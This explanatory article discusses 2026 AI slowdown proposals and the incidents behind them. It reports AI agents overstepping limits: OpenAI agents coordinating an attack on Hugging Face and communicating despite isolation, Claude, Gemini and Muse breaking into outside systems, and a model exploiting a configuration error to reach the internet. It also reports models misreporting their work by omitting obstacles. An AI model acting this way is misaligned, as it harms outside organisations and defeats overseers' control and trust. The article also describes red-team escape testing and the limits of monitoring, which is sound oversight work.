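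METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would have needed about 24 eight-hour days to read them all, so no human supervisor could have followed the exchange as it happened. OpenAI later set a 30-minute target for alerts, but that time is counted from when a detector reacts, so the target would have made no difference unless one had reacted.

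OpenAI ran the models without their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside the test environment. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the same models behave in a finished product, but much better evidence about supervision, since a company has the most reason to watch its agents closely when it has switched the safeguards off.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes a darker view, arguing in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He says the main things missing were agents that treated people as obstacles and an ambition to take full control. Those are large differences, but neither came from OpenAI's supervision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,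 adds that the agents did respect one limit, because they declined to manipulate people into helping them.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. OpenAI's agents also took over a page on a German wiki, and Fortune reports that the company had failed to disclose it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders waited months to hear about some of these cases, far longer than OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face.

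### Where the computing power went

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that hosts its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some other research resumed under stronger controls. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. The company acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research", but GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, less than two months after the attack.

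OpenAI's own data show that the effect of a restriction depends heavily on what it covers. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

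These percentages are enough to work out how the computing power was divided beforehand:

0.172 × other models' share = 0.85 × 0.592 × Astra-class share.

The other models must have had about 2.9 times as much as Astra, so Astra's share of the total was roughly a quarter. A week later its share was about 11%, but the total had fallen by only 2%. If the replacement work was half as useful as the work it replaced, the effective loss was about 9%, which is still small for a restriction on the company's best model.

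The August restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model secure, and OpenAI never presented it as a way to slow research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* is therefore too harsh in taking the data to show how little a safety restriction achieves, even in a company that wants it to work. Much of the Astra work that the restriction displaced was also safety work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in Astra-class experiments went to runs that tested safety and security improvements.

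The July shutdown closed a service that many projects shared, and the total computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Researchers could get around a restriction on one model by moving to another, but they couldn't get around the loss of the service. A rule that covers only the most capable models will therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and says discussions about pace should also cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

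### The September pause and the restart

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives 20 September as the date of the error, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so the later date must be right if the pause began soon after the incident.

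OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still offered limited internet access. The company repaired these and says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Models in training now browse a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet, a lasting change that removes their most direct way to harm an outside company.

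OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after the event. The day before, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, which suggests that OpenAI's own search had missed some. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the internet ban will last until OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards, a condition the company set and will judge for itself.

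In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after training resumed. InfoCity reports that both GPT-6.2 models reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. They also left known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. This fault is closely related to GPT-6.1 Astra's poor reporting, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than the shelved model.

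### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay did not follow a particular incident. In the meantime, Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and building computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

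Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, a little more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The delay is therefore a real sacrifice in a close race, though very small compared with the speed of AI progress. It also applies only to pre-training, so research can continue. If better algorithms keep tripling training efficiency each year, six more weeks of research would make the postponed run about 14% more effective (3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14).

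Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A company that takes four months to develop each generation would produce three a year with no wait. If all work on the next generation had to pause, it would produce about 2.7 a year with a 14-day wait, two with a 60-day wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait.

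The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei's legal version applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company might also avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Still, a wait of two or three months would give testers time to examine a model before it influenced its successor. Two weeks is hardly enough for that, since METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic just to estimate how fast the company was progressing.

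### What the proposals ask for

Proposals to slow or supervise automated research range from publishing a few numbers to stopping the work.

| Proposal | What it asks | Who would have to act | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports on progress towards RSI | Regular figures on how much research AI does | Developers, under a legal duty | Audit the records behind the figures |
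| British standards | Monitoring, openness about automated research, risk management | Developers, voluntarily | Inspect whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's and the right to report incidents | Anthropic and OpenAI by promise, others if a law requires it | Watch the work from inside |
| Safety case | Evidence of adequate safeguards before training continues past a threshold | Developers, by agreement or by law | Review the evidence and repeat the tests |
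| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successor | Developers, by law | Compare the end of training with records of the model's use |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A slower pace of AI development | The US government | Depends on the rules the government chooses |
| Verified pause | A halt to AI research and development, then a negotiated slowdown | The United States, China and their developers | Count chips, inspect data centres and place evaluators at each site |

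Reporting is the least demanding proposal. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. OpenAI and Pachocki both want governments to make such reports compulsory. Common definitions would matter as much as requiring reports, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently measure different things. Reports don't slow research by themselves, but without them a government can't tell when it needs a stronger measure.

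The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went further in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November. It warned that automation could speed up AI progress considerably in 2027, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safeguards would control much more capable systems. Inc. Russia (2026) gives the fullest account. Most of the letter's figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to one of these figures, OpenAI's use of agents in September would have cost an outside customer about twice what the company paid its researchers, not counting their shares.

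AISI is also concerned about partial automation, because errors that AI checkers miss can affect the next generation of models. Governments may learn about this late, since companies may never release some of their best models. AISI says that it doesn't know when or by how much progress will speed up, and that shortages of chips or data could slow it. It plans to publish draft standards within weeks, but they will be voluntary.

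### Evaluators and safety cases

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but answers to an outside organisation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving these evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for rivals. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, examine models during training and report incidents, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

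Such evaluators would make the public less dependent on what companies publish about themselves. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have told the public on 1 October that the company had resumed training. But this depends on what the evaluator is free to say, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show how limited that freedom can be. An evaluator also needs to keep its access, which could make it reluctant to criticise its host. A law could protect both its access and its right to publish, even if the company withdrew its promise to allow them.

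A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In AI, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, who would have to make the case before training a model past some level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed such rules on 30 November but disagree about who should judge. In OpenAI's version, AI companies agree on the standards among themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants public agencies, or testers they license, to examine models and have the power to block training or deployment.

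Amodei's version is better on this point, because a company that judges its own safety case has a strong reason to accept it. Both versions face the problem AISI describes. If nobody has reliable evidence that current safeguards will work on much more capable models, an honest safety case for such a model would fail, and the rule would amount to a pause until researchers found better evidence. A company under pressure might instead submit a weak case and hope the judge accepted it.

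### How to measure a threshold

A rule that applies above a certain level of capability needs a way to measure that level. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other tests, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company has promised to publish its own figures over time. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be that people can still monitor what the model does.

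Perplexity is easy to compute, but Pachocki accepts that it is hard to compare between companies. The result depends on the text a company uses for the test and on how the model divides that text into tokens. He also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company could stay below a limit and still make its model far more capable through post-training. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

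### Why a pause is hard to verify

Pachocki also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July, which asked the US government to pace AI development. In September he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Others want to go further and pause AI research and development. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, would do so as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

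Any such deal requires each side to know that the other has stopped. Data centres are hard to hide, but the computation inside them is easier to hide because the same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or test a safety method. A tracking system for exported chips, which one American bill would tighten, could show where the chips are but not what they are doing. By one estimate, final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, so a secret run could fit inside what looks like ordinary research.

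A limit on computing power also weakens over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that exceeds the limit today could fit under it next year with the same result. An agreement that stops only large training runs would still let agents search for more efficient algorithms with small experiments. Agents do well on bounded tasks like these, so much of the automation could continue during a pause in training.

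Whoever keeps going in secret may take the lead. Suppose that cheating brings a gain of G if nobody notices and a loss of L if someone does. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection > G / (G + L).

If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations. If the gain is three times the loss, they have to catch more than three-quarters. The real values are unknown, but under this formula a heavy penalty can partly make up for imperfect inspection. Verification also gets harder as recursive self-improvement gets closer, because being first would then be worth more.

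Honest companies have the same problem in a milder form. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". A company can pause for longer if it expects others to stop too, so inspection can lengthen pauses even if nobody intends to cheat.

### What an agreement would have to say

The pauses of 2026 show where an agreement would need exact wording. It would have to list the activities that stop, because the companies paused different combinations of pre-training, reinforcement learning, tests with tools and the use of finished models for research. It would also have to specify whether it covers one model, every model above a threshold or the whole research organisation, because OpenAI's restriction on Astra mostly moved computing power to other models.

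A pause would also need a rule for the computing power it frees. Selling that computing power to customers would earn money for the next round of training. If it went to safety research, someone would have to decide which experiments count, because methods that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful. A total ban on work with dangerous models would be a mistake, because OpenAI used Astra to test the protections it needed before it could resume.

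The agreement should set the conditions for restarting before the pause begins, and name someone other than the paused company to decide whether it has met them. It would need inspectors with access to usage records, a deadline for reporting violations, and a penalty large enough to deter them. It would also need to say how long the other companies must keep waiting if one refuses to join or a new rival appears, because otherwise the first serious competitor could end the agreement.

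### The case against slowing down

President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The serious argument for his policy is that slowing down could let China catch up. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, that lead would be gone in one to two years.

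Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making very capable AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which the American lead doesn't allow, so an international deal is probably necessary. The dispute is therefore partly about whether China would agree to a slowdown and keep to it, which neither side can know before negotiations begin. Christiano's reason for starting with a modest slowdown now is that governments and companies need time to build the security and oversight that would let them slow down further later.

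Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would delay benefits, above all in medicine, and risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises him for asserting that careful work can make the risks very small. thezvi thinks Anthropic's effort to lead by example also encourages others to race. Amodei's middle position depends on safety research keeping up with slightly slower frontier development, but AISI found no reliable evidence for this.

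ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Individual delays avoid some of the disruption of stopping everyone, and they let the company with the problem decide how to fix it. But they work only for problems that the company notices in time. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack after the victim did, and Meta's Muse broke into another company during a test in the summer.

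Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expects companies to withhold new capabilities from the public rather than slow their research. Withholding them could protect people from misuse, but it would also lengthen the developers' head start. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but it can use them for its own research after the 14-day wait.

Some critics regard the warnings as marketing, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. New rules could also hurt smaller companies more than leading ones, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture regulators. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although they were recovering from a fall the week before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and The Business Times' *‘Beyond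 our control’*.

A wish for publicity explains some of the tone of the warnings but not the main evidence for them. Hugging Face itself detected the attack, and a company that wanted free publicity would hardly break into another firm to get it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His sincerity makes it unlikely that the warnings are only a sales technique, although the forecast could still be wrong and a company can profit from talking about a danger it believes in.

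### Laws and promises

No American federal law requires RSI reports, embedded evaluators, safety cases or a waiting period. Anthropic can reverse its delay, and OpenAI can lift its internet ban. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The June export order was legally binding, but it restricted the use of finished models, not research.

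Britain has offered a plan rather than a law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on four principles: people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about the risks, independent experts can check them, and dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he will seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. The summit is in November 2027. If frontier capabilities keep growing at 14 points a year, by then they will have grown about as much as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

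The proposals have become more specific since early October. Amodei has expanded the three general steps he proposed in September into a list of demands for Congress, including risk assessments that cover models companies use only internally. He also opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. OpenAI has moved from calling for compulsory reporting to proposing limits on capability, though it would leave companies to agree on those limits among themselves. The Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

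The measures closest to becoming law deal with exports. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on AI chips and other advanced technology, and lawmakers are negotiating whether to include them in a defence bill that has to pass before the end of 2026. The bills could slow foreign developers, giving American companies more room to pause, but would not require any American company to pause.
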